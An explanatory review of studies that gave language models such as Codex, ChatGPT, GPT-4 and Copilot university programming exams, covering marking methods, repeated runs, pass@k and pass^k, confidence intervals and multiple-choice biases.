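# Large language models in university programming and computer science exams: what the tests show about reliability

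## How a language model is made to sit an exam

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers written requests with text or code. Since 2021, researchers have given LLMs real university exam questions in programming, data structures, algorithms and computer graphics, and compared their marks with those of students on the same questions. An early test used Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public code. Many later tests used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat program.

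Much of this work came from teachers who worried that a student with no knowledge of programming could pass a course by copying a model's answers. Exams are also a convenient way to measure the model itself, because the questions, the marking scheme and a few dozen or a few hundred human scores already exist. A course's own exam is the right test of whether a student could pass that course by copying, but one exam from one department is a small and rather arbitrary sample for judging how good a model is at computer science.

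*A systematic review of research on large language models* (Zhu, Xu and Ericson, 2025) found 42 empirical studies of LLMs in university programming education from 2023 to March 2024. Sixteen evaluated how well the tools perform, and only four used exam data.

Models have improved since then. Yan, Xiong and colleagues note in *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) that the models of late 2026 solve many routine programming problems. The strongest can often do a software job that would take a skilled developer a full day. An exam mark from 2021 or 2023 therefore shows how one model performed at the time, not how current models perform.

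### What the courses examine

Universities commonly call their first programming course CS1 and the next one CS2. The labels go back to a 1978 model curriculum from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. CS1 covers topics such as variables, loops and functions. CS2 traditionally covers data structures, ways of arranging data (lists, queues, trees) so that a program can find and change it efficiently.

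The labels "CS1" and "CS2" may not convey much. Hertz (2010), in *What Do "CS1" and "CS2" Mean?*, surveyed instructors and got 58 complete responses about CS1 and 41 about CS2. The instructors agreed to some extent on the importance of the most basic topics, such as functions and control constructs (loops and conditional branches), but on little else. A few said that CS2 was not their main data structures course. So when a model scores 80% "in CS1", the score applies to one department's version of the course.

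Later courses are more specialised. In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), Bordt and von Luxburg gave ChatGPT a second-year algorithms exam covering sorting, graph traversal and dynamic programming (solving a problem by storing the answers to smaller versions of it). In *An Eye for an AI* (2024), Feng, Denny and colleagues used questions from a third-year computer graphics course, which covers topics from linear algebra to lighting and ray tracing.

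Writing code carries the most marks, at least in first courses. Simon, Sheard and colleagues (2012), in *Introductory programming*, classified 469 questions from 20 exams at ten institutions. Code-writing questions carried 54% of the marks, short answers 28%, multiple choice 17%, and drawings less than 2%. The mix varied a lot between exams. One was entirely multiple choice, and two required no code writing. The code-writing category also includes Parsons problems, in which the student puts shuffled lines of a program back in order.

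Tracing a program means working out by hand what it does. Given code that sets x to 3, doubles it twice and prints the result, a student would have to answer 12. Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Thrilled by Your Progress!*, point out that LLMs are not trained to simulate running code and depend heavily on cues such as function names. Tracing questions are often multiple choice, and a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

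Written proofs and explanations appear mostly in algorithms courses. One item (a single exam question with its own mark) in Bordt and von Luxburg's exam asked for a proof that the square root of n grows more slowly than n to the power 2/3. Test cases can't check such an answer, so somebody has to read it. Images matter most in graphics, where the picture may be the question itself. Of the 101 test questions that Feng and colleagues collected, 34 contained images. A typical one shows a shape before and after a transformation and asks for the code that performs it.

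### From question paper to mark

Feng and colleagues describe their procedure as four steps: collect the questions, convert them into a form the model accepts, fetch the responses, and judge whether they are correct. Comparison with students is a fifth step. At every step, the researcher makes a choice that can change the score.

The first step is to choose the questions. Bordt and von Luxburg complain that most earlier tests on university exams used only the parts that suited the model, for example by dropping every question with an image. They used their whole exam, which they had written before they thought of the experiment. Old exams can also be contaminated, meaning that the questions or their answers are in the model's training data. Bordt and von Luxburg queried ChatGPT on the date of the exam, so the model cannot have seen that exam in training. However, they think it reasonable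 to assume that it had seen many similar exercises with solutions, since the topics are standard and such exercises are common on the internet.

The next step turns each question into a prompt, the text (and any image) that the model receives. The simplest method is to copy the question word for word, as Denny, Prather and colleagues report in *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* (2023) for two exams that they gave to Codex. Savelka and colleagues used a template that put an instruction and a solved example before the question, a technique known as few-shot prompting, to get an answer without an explanation. When a programming task was too long for the model, they shortened the instructions or split the task. Such edits matter because prompts that mean nearly the same thing can produce quite different results.

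When a model accepts only text, researchers have to edit exam questions that contain images. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), text-only models answering multiple-choice questions got a meaningless file name in place of each picture, which gives a lower bound on the score, while models that accept images got the picture itself. For all questions with free-form answers, the researchers transcribed any picture into words. *ChatGPT as a Solver and Grader of Programming Exams written in Spanish* (2024) reports deleting the exam's two figures because the text already contained the same information. The figures in Bordt and von Luxburg's exam were written as code, so they could paste in the code. Transcription seems the most troublesome of these methods, because the person describing a diagram has to decide what matters in it, and that decision may be a large part of what the question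 tests. Feng and colleagues limited their descriptions to details that a capable student could provide, and ran the questions both with descriptions and with the real images.

The researcher then collects one or more independent answers, called runs, to each prompt. Runs can differ because the model picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Savelka and colleagues set it to zero and took one answer to each multiple-choice question. Feng and colleagues set it to 0.75 and took ten. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature merely to get steadier scores. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to the right answer on one true/false question and 40% on another. At temperature zero it gets the first right every time and the second wrong every time, so the results no longer show that both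 were close.

A run may also include several attempts with feedback in between. On programming projects, Savelka and colleagues used an autograder, a program that marks code by running it on prepared test cases. They passed its comments back to the model until the model got full marks or stopped changing its solution. That is fair if students may resubmit too. Students could do so without penalty in the graphics course, but wrong submissions lost marks in the Codex exams.

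An autograder marks code quickly and consistently, but the process usually still involves some human judgement. Denny and colleagues ran Codex's programs on the same test cases as the students' programs, but first corrected trivial formatting errors such as a missing comma, reasoning that a student using Codex would do the same. Written answers need an examiner, and one who knows that a machine wrote a strange answer may treat it more harshly or more generously than the same answer from a student. Bordt and von Luxburg therefore copied ChatGPT's answers by hand onto an exam sheet and put it among those of about 200 students, so that the teaching assistants marked it without knowing. One assistant still missed a partial mistake worth half a point.

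The third option is model marking, in which a language model marks the answers. It scales well, but the marks depend on how the researcher words the request. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), which covers two computer science exams, the same model's marks were on average too low when it was told to be strict and too high when it was told to be lenient.

A model's mark is easier to interpret alongside students' marks. On the Spanish exam, 90 students averaged 57.55% and only five scored above 90%, so a model with 70% would have done well. Researchers often report a rank or a percentile, the share of students who scored below a given mark. Denny and colleagues, for instance, ranked Codex 17th among 71 students. A pass is less informative because pass marks vary. ChatGPT narrowly passed Bordt and von Luxburg's exam with 20.5 points out of 40 because the pass mark was 20, but two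 of the Python courses that Savelka and colleagues used require 70% on every test.

### Model reliability and test reliability

The reliability of an exam result can mean two things. Model reliability is how dependably a model gives a correct answer when the same question is repeated or reworded. Test reliability is how far the score would stay the same with other questions, other markers or another run. A model might give identical answers every time, yet its score on an eight-question exam would still be a poor predictor of its score on another eight questions. A test with thousands of questions can establish very precisely that a model is right about half the time, even if the questions it gets right change from run to run.

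For test reliability there is a standard calculation. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions, so that the score is an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. If each answer is simply right or wrong, p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions, then the standard error of the score, roughly its typical distance from the true value, is

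√( p(1 − p) / n )

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. For a score of 80% on 23 tasks, the number in the Codex exams, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 23), or about 0.083, and the interval is plus or minus 16 points. The true figure could plausibly be as low as 64% or as high as 96%, which in many courses is the difference between a middling student and the best one. For a score of 84% on the 530 questions in Savelka and colleagues' multiple-choice set, the standard error is about 0.016 and the interval is plus or minus 3 points. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

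The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but exam questions often aren't. Parts (a), (b) and (c) may all concern the same program, and a model that misreads the program gets all three wrong. Miller shows how to correct for such clusters. On one reading test, with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. Exams with partial marks or unequal weights also need a more general version of the formula. The interval applies only to a hypothetical pool of questions like those in the test, so a narrow interval around a score on Python multiple-choice questions doesn't show how the model would do on a written exam in Java.

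Running each question several times makes a test score more reliable, but only up to a point. Miller separates the error into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the randomness of each answer. More runs shrink only the second part. In his example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. A second run per question then cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. With 23 such questions, the confidence interval would be about plus or minus 20 points after one run and still about 12 after an unlimited number. With only one run, the noise can easily be larger than the difference between models. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, two tests of the same model can give scores that differ by more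 than the published gap between two different models.

### Several runs at the same question

For model reliability the repeated runs are the whole point. Let p now be the chance that a single run answers one particular question correctly, and suppose that the runs are independent. The chance that all k runs fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that every run succeeds is

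p^k

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service programs, uses pass@k for the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and introduced pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. If a model has a 50% chance of success on each run, then over ten runs pass@k is 99.9% and pass^k is about 0.1%. If the chance is 90%, pass@k is almost 100%, but pass^k is only 35%. If that model answered the same question for ten students, at least one of them would get a wrong answer about 65% of the time.

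The relevant measure depends on how the model is used. For a student who can resubmit until the autograder accepts the program, it is pass@k. For a student who copies out one proof and cannot check it, it is p. For someone who wants to rely on the model without checking its answers, it is pass^k.

Both formulas apply to one question at a time, so putting the average score for a whole exam into them is a mistake. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that Feng and colleagues tested on graphics questions, got 31.8% of its individual attempts at the programming questions right. With p = 0.318 and k = 10, the first formula predicts at least one success on about 98% of questions, but only 28 of the 55 sets of ten attempts (50.9%) included a success. The model averaged a little over six successes in those 28 sets and failed every attempt in the other 27. More attempts would presumably have done little for most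 of the 27. The correct method is to calculate the chance for each question and then average the results.

Guessing pass^k from an average is just as wrong, but here the guess is too low. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. These are not exam questions, but an exam study would need the same design. Claude Opus 5, the best of the 18, succeeded in 66.5% of single runs. If that had been its chance on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row. It did so on 47.5% of the tasks, because its failures were concentrated in the others. Kimi-K3 was only nine points behind on single runs, at 57.4%, but succeeded all 20 times on just 17.6% of tasks. With one run per task, the two models would have looked fairly similar.

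## Codex on introductory programming and data structures exams

Five computing education researchers, Finnie-Ansley, Denny, Becker, Luxton-Reilly and Prather, gave Codex two university exams in September 2021, a few weeks after OpenAI opened the model to outside developers. Their paper, *The Robots Are Coming*, came out in January 2022 and was the first in a computing education venue to measure how well a language model writes code. All five also co-wrote the later article by Denny and colleagues, which describes the study again and adds a newer model's marks.

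### Two Python exams

The two exams came from a first Python course, and students had already taken both. They had 11 and 12 questions, all of which required writing code. An easy question was to add up a series of simulated dice rolls. A harder one was to find the largest value in a dictionary, Python's table of keys and values, and return a sorted list of every key with that value. If Ann has 3 points and Bob and Cleo have 5 each, the program should return Bob and Cleo.

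The researchers put the questions to Codex unaltered and ran its programs on the students' test cases. According to *The Robots are Here* (Prather, Becker and colleagues, 2023), a working-group report that repeated the test with newer models, when a program failed the researchers asked for another until one passed or they reached a limit of ten. They counted each hand correction of a trivial formatting error as one more submission. Codex lost marks for wrong submissions on the same scale as students, so the hand corrections also counted against it.

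Codex scored 15.7 out of 20 (78.5%) on the first exam and 19.5 out of 25 (78.0%) on the second. Denny and colleagues compared these marks with those of the 71 students who completed both exams in 2020. On the average of the two exams, Codex came 17th, ahead of about 77% of the students.

Much of Codex's 78% came from second and later tries. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) reports that Codex solved only 10 of the 23 questions (43.5%) on its first try, leaving trivial formatting errors aside. The penalties for trying again must have been light, because when Prather and colleagues later gave the first exam to GPT-4, a newer OpenAI model, it needed five extra submissions across four questions and still scored 19.9 out of 20 (99.5%). The 78% therefore resembles pass@k, and it greatly overstates the chance that any single program from Codex was right.

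Students could also resubmit, under the same rules. A student whose program fails can look at the failure and repair the program, but Codex produced another program from the same prompt. Generating new programs this way works well when the model is right some of the time and badly when it makes the same mistake every time.

Codex did poorly on questions that banned a particular language feature, such as `split()`, a built-in function that cuts a sentence into words. Examiners ban it to find out whether students can do the same job with a loop. Codex often used the banned function anyway, and the autograder rejected the program. OpenAI had trained Codex on code from more than 50 million public repositories, in which `split()` is the normal way to do this, and that is presumably why Codex used it despite the instruction.

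Codex also did poorly on questions about patterns made of text characters, such as a triangle of asterisks. It did worst when it had to work out the rule from a few sample inputs and outputs. People find this fairly natural because they can see the shape, whereas Codex had only the characters in sequence.

### The Rainfall problem

Giving a model up to ten tries per question and stopping at the first success is a poor test of its consistency. To measure consistency, the researchers used the Rainfall problem, a much-studied beginners' exercise in averaging a collection of values such as daily rainfall. The arithmetic is easy, but the program must also handle impossible values, such as a negative amount of rain, and cases where no values are left to average, which is the difficult part.

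Teachers and researchers have written many versions of the problem, which differ on these points. Simon's version counts a day with negative rainfall as a day with zero rain. For the readings 6, −2 and 3, the average is therefore 9 divided by 3, or 3. A program that discards the negative day gives 9 divided by 2, or 4.5, which would be correct for some other versions.

The researchers asked Codex for 50 answers to each of seven wordings and ran each of the 350 resulting programs on ten test cases. Codex averaged close to 50% across all the wordings.

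An average like this can arise in different ways. If half the programs passed all ten test cases and the other half passed none, a student who copied one program would have an even chance of full marks. If every program passed exactly five, the student would have no chance. Denny and colleagues found that Codex did badly when the input held no valid values, and this weakness probably produced many partly correct programs. For example, a program that adds up the numbers and divides by how many there are will work on every ordinary list but crash on an empty one, because it divides by zero.

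The effective sample is also smaller than 3,500, because all the results come from one exercise in seven wordings, and programs written for the same wording tend to fail the same test cases for the same reason. The experiment is informative about how Codex performs on Rainfall but provides little evidence about how it would perform on other exercises.

To see how much the programs differed, the researchers also counted the lines in each, ignoring blank lines and comments, and classified the general approach. The same prompt produced programs with varied structures, although Codex mostly used the method a teacher would expect: a for-loop when the numbers came in a list, and a while-loop when the program had to read them one at a time. Part of the variety may come from the temperature setting, which was fairly high (0.9) on the exam questions.

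Codex's answers to the same question vary, which can make copying harder for teachers to detect because two students who both copy from it may hand in programs that don't look alike. A student who copies may also get an incorrect program even if Codex has answered the same question correctly before.

### The data structures exams

In *My AI Wants to Know If This Will Be on the Exam* (2023), Finnie-Ansley, Denny and colleagues tried Codex on programming questions from past exams in the next course, CS2. Codex again placed in the top 25% of students.

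Becker and Mac Namee (2024) write in *Generative AI in Computing Education* that Codex performed almost as well on the data structures exams as on the CS1 exams. Becker worked on both studies. Taken at face value, this suggests that Codex could also handle the more advanced material.

However, the CS2 exams may not have tested data structures much. Prather and colleagues obtained the questions, and two of them independently sorted these by the kind of course each would suit. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (this measure corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1). They judged 83.3% of the questions suitable for an introductory course. Relatively few questions asked about data structures or object-oriented code, which bundles data with the functions that work on it. Most were small exercises that a single function could solve.

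Hertz's survey showed that instructors disagree about what belongs in CS2, so the department may have had good reasons for such an exam. The result is still weak evidence that Codex could handle linked lists and trees.

### The same exams with newer models

In 2023 the working group repeated the CS1 study with three newer systems, using question texts and test cases from the original researchers. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model at the time. GPT-3.5 was the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, which most students were likely to use. GitHub Copilot, which was also free for students, suggests code inside a programmer's editor. The rerun wasn't independent, because four of the five original researchers belonged to the group, but the test cases left markers little to judge beyond which formatting errors were trivial.

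The group kept the original exam procedure, with up to ten tries per question and, for the two GPT models, a temperature of 0.9. Copilot doesn't take a prompt in the same way, so they pasted each question into an empty file and accepted the first suggestion. This is how the three systems did on the 23 exam questions and, in the last column, on the seven Rainfall wordings:

| System | Passed on first try | Passed on first try after a trivial fix | Passed on a later try | Failed all ten tries | Rainfall wordings solved |
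|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Copilot | 16 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Denny and colleagues converted GPT-4's results into marks of 99.5% on the first exam and 94.4% on the second. Only three of the 71 students did better overall. Becker and Mac Namee report instead that GPT-4 got full marks on every question except one, where it got 90%. That doesn't fit the question-by-question results, because GPT-4 failed the last question of the second exam all ten times.

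None of the three systems solved that question, which asked for a program that draws bar graphs out of text characters, with the heights taken from a dictionary. Many of Copilot's programs wouldn't run, and many of the others printed the same graph whatever the input was. Codex had lost marks on text patterns two years earlier, so this weakness remained even though the systems had improved greatly at everything else.

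One of Copilot's other two failures was on a question that asked for all the words in a sentence that begin with a given letter. Students were told that the sentence would end with a full stop, but Copilot never removed it. Such a program fails only when the last word begins with the given letter. For the letter "d" and the sentence "The cat saw the dog.", for example, it prints "dog." with the full stop attached.

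The other question was to put four numbers in order using only the functions `min()` and `max()`, without lists, loops or if-statements. The smallest and largest are easy to find this way. To get the middle two, one can split the numbers into two pairs, take the larger of the two pair minimums and the smaller of the two pair maximums, and then order those. Copilot respected the ban, unlike Codex with `split()`, but the logic was wrong in all ten programs. GPT-3.5 solved the problem on the first try and GPT-4 on the third.

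Copilot finished last in the table, even though it passed as many questions on the first try as GPT-4 and two more than GPT-3.5. Further tries helped it little. Prather and colleagues noticed that its answers to one question varied less than those of the other two systems, and suspect that it ran at a lower temperature. Extra tries add little when the wrong programs are nearly identical, so a rule that allows ten tries favors a system whose answers vary, though for most other purposes a user would want consistent answers.

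The two Rainfall figures can't be used to measure progress from Codex to GPT-4 because they were calculated differently. Codex's 50% was an average over all its answers, 50 per wording, while GPT-4's seven out of seven means that it succeeded at least once in ten tries on each wording. Denny and colleagues write that the rerun took place under identical conditions and that GPT-4 solved every variant, but the conditions were the same only for the exam questions. For Rainfall, the working group used the exam procedure instead of collecting 50 answers per wording. If even half of Codex's programs for a wording had been fully correct, ten tries would almost certainly have included one, and Codex too would have counted as solving that wording.

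GPT-3.5 failed on Simon's wording because all ten of its programs ignored the negative days, despite the explicit instruction to count them as days with zero rain. Copilot made the same mistake. On two other wordings, none of Copilot's programs handled an empty list, which was also Codex's weak point in 2021. Prather and colleagues add that some of the wordings don't specify what should happen when the list is empty, which a student in an exam might ask about.

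Rainfall may also have been in GPT-4's training data, since it is a famous exercise with published solutions. The exam questions are probably safer, because the group had to ask the original researchers for them, but outsiders can't inspect the training data to check. Testing successive models on the same exam is a good design, and researchers in Tartu later used it on a Java course.

### What 17th place in a class measures

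The result supported the teachers' worry about copying. Someone who could paste in a question, submit the answer, try again after a failure and add a missing comma would have outscored about three quarters of the class.

Codex's exam mark doesn't show that it could program as well as a student in the top quarter. A mark supports that kind of conclusion about a student because a person who can write twenty short programs can nearly always also follow an instruction not to use `split()`, notice that a list might be empty, and explain what the code does. The teacher therefore tests the first ability and assumes the others. Codex wrote programs that most of the class couldn't, but it ignored restrictions that a weak student would have understood.

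The students also had a time limit, a grade at stake and typically only a few months of teaching, whereas Codex had no time pressure and had been trained on 159 gigabytes of code. A student who comes 17th under exam conditions could probably do better with another hour or another term, but Codex's mark is not evidence that it could improve in the same way. If the aim is to compare what the two could do without exam pressure, the rank overstates Codex's ability relative to the students'.

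Codex was also at a disadvantage because it hadn't attended the lectures, where the teacher may have shown what a text pattern should look like. The researchers also didn't try to improve the prompts, as a determined student would have. Better prompts do help, but Denny and colleagues cite work in which code-generating models failed to solve up to 20% of introductory problems adequately even after experts had reworded the descriptions. The rank alone is not enough to tell whether Codex's advantages outweighed its disadvantages.

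Codex's rank also depends on who else is in the class. The comparison included only the 71 students who completed both exams. Students who dropped out or missed an exam are probably weaker on average, so Codex might have looked even better against the full enrolment. At a more selective university, the same answers would have ranked lower.

Codex only narrowly placed in the top quartile. A quarter of 71 is just under 18, so it would have missed the cutoff if it had ranked one or two places lower. With only 23 questions, its score is also uncertain by about 17 points either way, and another pair of exams from the same teacher could well have put it in the middle of the class or near the top. The published rank comes from a single sitting, whereas researchers in Bucharest later had models take a whole algorithms exam repeatedly.

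The best evidence for the stronger claim is that Codex ranked about as high among students in CS2 as in CS1, as a good CS1 student usually would. But most of the CS2 questions were introductory, so the result is closer to a second CS1 exam than to a test of whether the skill carries over to the next course.

Results from other courses in the same period were weaker. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* describes a test by Berrezueta-Guzman and Krusche in which ChatGPT's answers would have passed an introductory programming course, but with a grade of only 55%. Popovici (2024), in *ChatGPT in the classroom*, gave ChatGPT all 72 lab exercises from a second-year course in functional programming, a style that builds programs out of functions and avoids changing stored values. It got 68% right on its first response, which Popovici considers comparable to an average student, and 86%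 after follow-up questions. These were coursework exercises rather than exams, and the model was ChatGPT rather than Codex, but the results suggest that a top-quarter place in one course didn't guarantee a strong result in another.

The working group also tested GPT-4, which came fourth in the CS1 class, on two other collections of problems. Prather and colleagues gave it one try at each of 385 introductory Python problems from the United States Air Force Academy. It solved only 45.4%, in large part because many questions referred to a data file or starting code that the researchers didn't have. On the 236 problems that were complete and had valid tests, GPT-4 solved 74.1%, or 86.8% if one also accepts programs that had the wrong structure or used an unexpected library.

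GPT-4 scored about 74% on this test, down from about 97% on the CS1 exams, though the questions were at roughly the same level. The number of tries explains some of the gap, since the exam allowed ten and this test allowed one. The group believes GPT-4 was truly wrong on fewer than 5% of the problems, because many of the remaining errors were superficial, such as failing to round to one decimal place as the example showed. They expect an extra instruction in the prompt would fix these, but they didn't test that. A student who made the same slip in an exam would lose the marks.

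The second collection, 4,946 problems taken from coding websites, was much harder. With one try at each problem, GPT-4 passed every test on 62.9% of those labelled introductory and 10.8% of those at competition level. Few of the 71 students would have done well on the competition problems either, so these results don't show how GPT-4 compares with them. GPT-4 could place fourth in that class and still fail about nine in ten competition problems because a first-year exam covers only a small part of the range of programming.

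An autograder also checks only the output. Popovici read ChatGPT's correct solutions as a teacher would and found only 57% of them legible, meaning that a student could learn from the code. One exercise asked for the first n elements of a list. The natural solution takes the first element and then applies the same function to the rest. ChatGPT instead used a helper function to collect the elements in reverse order, then reversed the result. The program would get full marks from an autograder, but Popovici worries that a student who reads it will think the reversal is necessary.

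## GPT-3 to GPT-4 on 530 multiple-choice questions about Python

All 23 questions in the Codex exams required writing a program. Many Python courses rely instead on multiple-choice tests, in which students often have to say what an existing program does. In 2023 Jaromir Savelka and other researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave the same 530 multiple-choice questions to four successive OpenAI models. The oldest got 37.5% right and the newest 84.1%.

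Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, a close relative of the first ChatGPT, in *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?* Text-davinci-002 answered 301 of the 530 questions correctly (56.8%), and text-davinci-003 answered 341 (64.3%). Later papers added the older text-davinci-001, which answered 199 correctly (37.5%), and GPT-4, which answered 446 (84.1%). The researchers call text-davinci-001 "GPT-3" and text-davinci-003 "GPT-3.5".

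Some of these totals are uncertain. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports 342 correct answers for text-davinci-002 instead of 301, on the same questions with the same settings, and 347 for text-davinci-003 instead of 341. The improvement from one model to the next is therefore 40 questions in one paper and five in the other, and the researchers don't explain the difference. GPT-4's 446 is probably a small error, because its scores by course and by question type both add up to 448.

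### From single answers to a passed course

Two online courses from OpenEDG supplied 297 of the questions: 149 came from Python Essentials 1, for beginners, and 148 from Python Essentials 2, for intermediate learners. Practical Programming with Python supplied the other 233, although most of its grade comes from programming projects. Of the 530 questions, 236 are for practice and 294 come from graded tests.

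For the older models, the prompt opened by describing a very intelligent bot that can always pick the right choice. The question came next, then the options, each on its own line and labeled with a capital letter, and finally the words "The correct answer:". These models continue the text they are given, so the natural continuation was one of the options. Only GPT-4's prompt included a solved example, with the reply "B. print", so a little of GPT-4's gain may come from that example.

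The researchers then compared the model's answers with the answer key. Some questions have more than one right option, and partly right answers earned no credit. Each model answered each question once, at temperature zero.

To pass either Python Essentials course, a student needs 70% on each of five tests, one for each unit and one on the whole course. GPT-3 failed all ten tests. GPT-3.5 passed one test in the first course and three in the second, so it failed both courses, though it averaged 67.9% in the second. GPT-4 passed all ten, with averages of 85.0% and 89.6%. The researchers report no student scores, so the pass mark is the only comparison with people.

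The 70% rule is stricter than it sounds, because scoring below 70% on one test is enough to fail the course. The tests in the first course have 10, 20, 20, 22 and 35 questions. If the questions are independent, a student with an 80% chance of answering each one correctly would pass all five tests only about 59% of the time. At 85%, GPT-4's average, the student would pass all five about 87% of the time. Savelka and colleagues write that GPT-4 does well enough to "reliably pass" these tests, but GPT-4 took each test once, and a model that failed the course one time in eight could easily have produced the same result.

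### Which types of question were hard

The researchers sorted the questions by what the student has to do. In a true/false question, the student judges one statement, such as `2 + 2 != 2 * 2` (false, because `!=` means "is not equal to"). In a related type, the student picks the true or the false statement from several. In finish-the-statement questions, the student completes a sentence, for example one about what the `**` operator does (it raises a number to a power). Output questions show a program and ask what it prints, and fill-in questions leave a gap in a program. The "other" group holds the rest, such as a question about how many times a loop prints an X.

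Savelka (2023), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-4*, gives these shares of correct answers:

| Type | Questions | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without code: true/false | 25 | 52% | 80% | 92% |
| Without code: pick the true or false statement | 44 | 27% | 61% | 80% |
| Without code: finish the statement | 56 | 75% | 89% | 100% |
| Without code: other | 47 | 53% | 79% | 91% |
| With code: true/false | 23 | 52% | 43% | 57% |
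| With code: pick the true or false statement | 26 | 38% | 42% | 62% |
| With code: finish the statement | 27 | 37% | 81% | 93% |
| With code: predict the output | 110 | 25% | 48% | 78% |
| With code: fill in the blank | 13 | 38% | 85% | 92% |
| With code: other | 159 | 26% | 67% | 87% |

All three models did well at finishing statements without code, which is close to their training task of predicting how a text continues. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worst at judging statements about code, while GPT-3 did worst at predicting output. On the true/false questions with code, GPT-4 got 13 of 23 right, barely better than chance. The 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 20 points, so 23 questions are too few to show whether GPT-4 was guessing.

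Every model scored lower on questions with code, but the gap was smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 got 77.9% of the questions without code and 59.5% of those with code, while GPT-4 got 91.3% and 81.3%. Savelka and colleagues add that the questions with code may be harder in themselves. Student scores on the same questions would have shown whether they are.

Each newer model also got some questions wrong that its predecessor had got right. GPT-3.5 corrected 192 of GPT-3's 331 mistakes and made 44 new ones. GPT-4 corrected 125 of GPT-3.5's 183 and made 26 new ones. GPT-3 probably got some of the 44 right by luck. Still, a teacher who had checked which questions a model could answer would have had to check again after each release.

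### Two programs and a division by zero

Savelka and colleagues illustrate the trouble with code using a very short program. It reads the user's input as text, converts the text to a whole number, divides that number by the number of characters in the text and prints the result. If it tries to divide by zero, it prints "Very bad input..." instead. For the input 22, the program divides 22 by 2 and prints 11.0.

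The question is what the program prints for the input 0, and the options are 0.0 and "Very bad input...". The text "0" has one character, so the program divides 0 by 1 and prints 0.0. The error message can never appear, because only an empty text has zero characters, and the program would crash earlier when converting that text to a number.

ChatGPT wrongly chose "Very bad input...", but it correctly explained the program line by line, including the line with the division, and wrote a correct program from a description in words. A student who could do both would almost certainly get the question right. GPT-3 failed all three tasks, and GPT-4 got all three right.

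In one question from the courses, the user enters 2 and 4, which the program stores as x and y. The program is written to replace x with x // y, then replace y with y // x, and print y. The `//` operator divides and rounds down, so x becomes 2 // 4, which is 0. The next step divides 4 by 0, and the program crashes. The code contains no error message, so the only way to find the error is to keep track of x after it changes. GPT-3.5 got this question wrong and GPT-4 got it right.

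The researchers' explanation is that models are trained on code with comments and documentation, which contains plenty of information about what programs are for but few records of what they do when they run. On this account, ChatGPT picked the message about division by zero because an input of 0 looks like the case the message was written for. The explanation fits both examples, but the researchers had not tested it. They proposed sorting the questions into those about purpose and those about actual behaviour, and comparing the scores.

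GPT-4's mistakes give the explanation some support. Savelka and colleagues reviewed the 67 questions with code that GPT-4 got wrong, sometimes changing the prompt and asking again. In 13 cases, it had answered based on what the code seemed meant to do. In one, the line that prints the result was commented out, but GPT-4 answered as if it would run. Another 19 questions needed several steps of reasoning, and GPT-4 got some of them right when told to explain its answer. Thirteen questions were arguably ambiguous.

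Of the remaining 22, GPT-4 got eight right when the researchers raised the temperature and answered the other 14 inconsistently, so about a third of its mistakes with code depended on the run. But the researchers looked only at wrong answers. Some of GPT-4's 291 correct answers to questions with code may have been just as unstable, so its score of 84.1% could be higher or lower than its average over many runs.

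### Guessing, option order and lucky answers

A multiple-choice score includes some correct guesses. The usual correction assumes that a student either knows the answer or picks at random among m options. If k is the share of answers known and s is the score, then s = k + (1 − k)/m, and therefore

k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

If every question had four options, GPT-3's score of 37.5% would correspond to knowing 17% of the answers and guessing the rest at random, GPT-3.5's 64.3% to knowing 52%, and GPT-4's 84.1% to knowing 79%. The gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would then be 62 points instead of 47. This correction is rough because the number of options varied, some questions had several right answers, and test takers can often rule out an option or two.

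Savelka and colleagues don't report a chance score, but they compare the models with a simple program that always picks the option sharing the most words with the question. It got 23.4% overall and 44% on true/false questions without code, so shared words give away few of the answers, but this doesn't measure guessing. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) calculates the score expected from random guessing, and two smaller models did not score significantly above it.

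The order of the options can also affect the score. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023), reordering the options noticeably changed the accuracy of GPT-4 and of InstructGPT, the model family that includes text-davinci-001. *CodeMMLU* (2024) reports the same for code completion questions, where putting the right answer at B raised accuracy by 15.49% on average. The preferred position varies by model. In *SCOPE* (2025), ChatGPT models tended to pick the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to pick the last.

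Savelka and colleagues don't mention reordering the options. A model's preference for certain positions may have little effect on their totals, because a preference for A helps when A is right and hurts when it isn't. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the right answer to each of four positions and found that some models avoided D. The ordinary score was still very close to the average over the four positions, since the right answers in that test were spread about evenly. A group of 13 or 23 questions could easily have a lopsided answer key, so a position preference is more likely to distort the scores for single question types.

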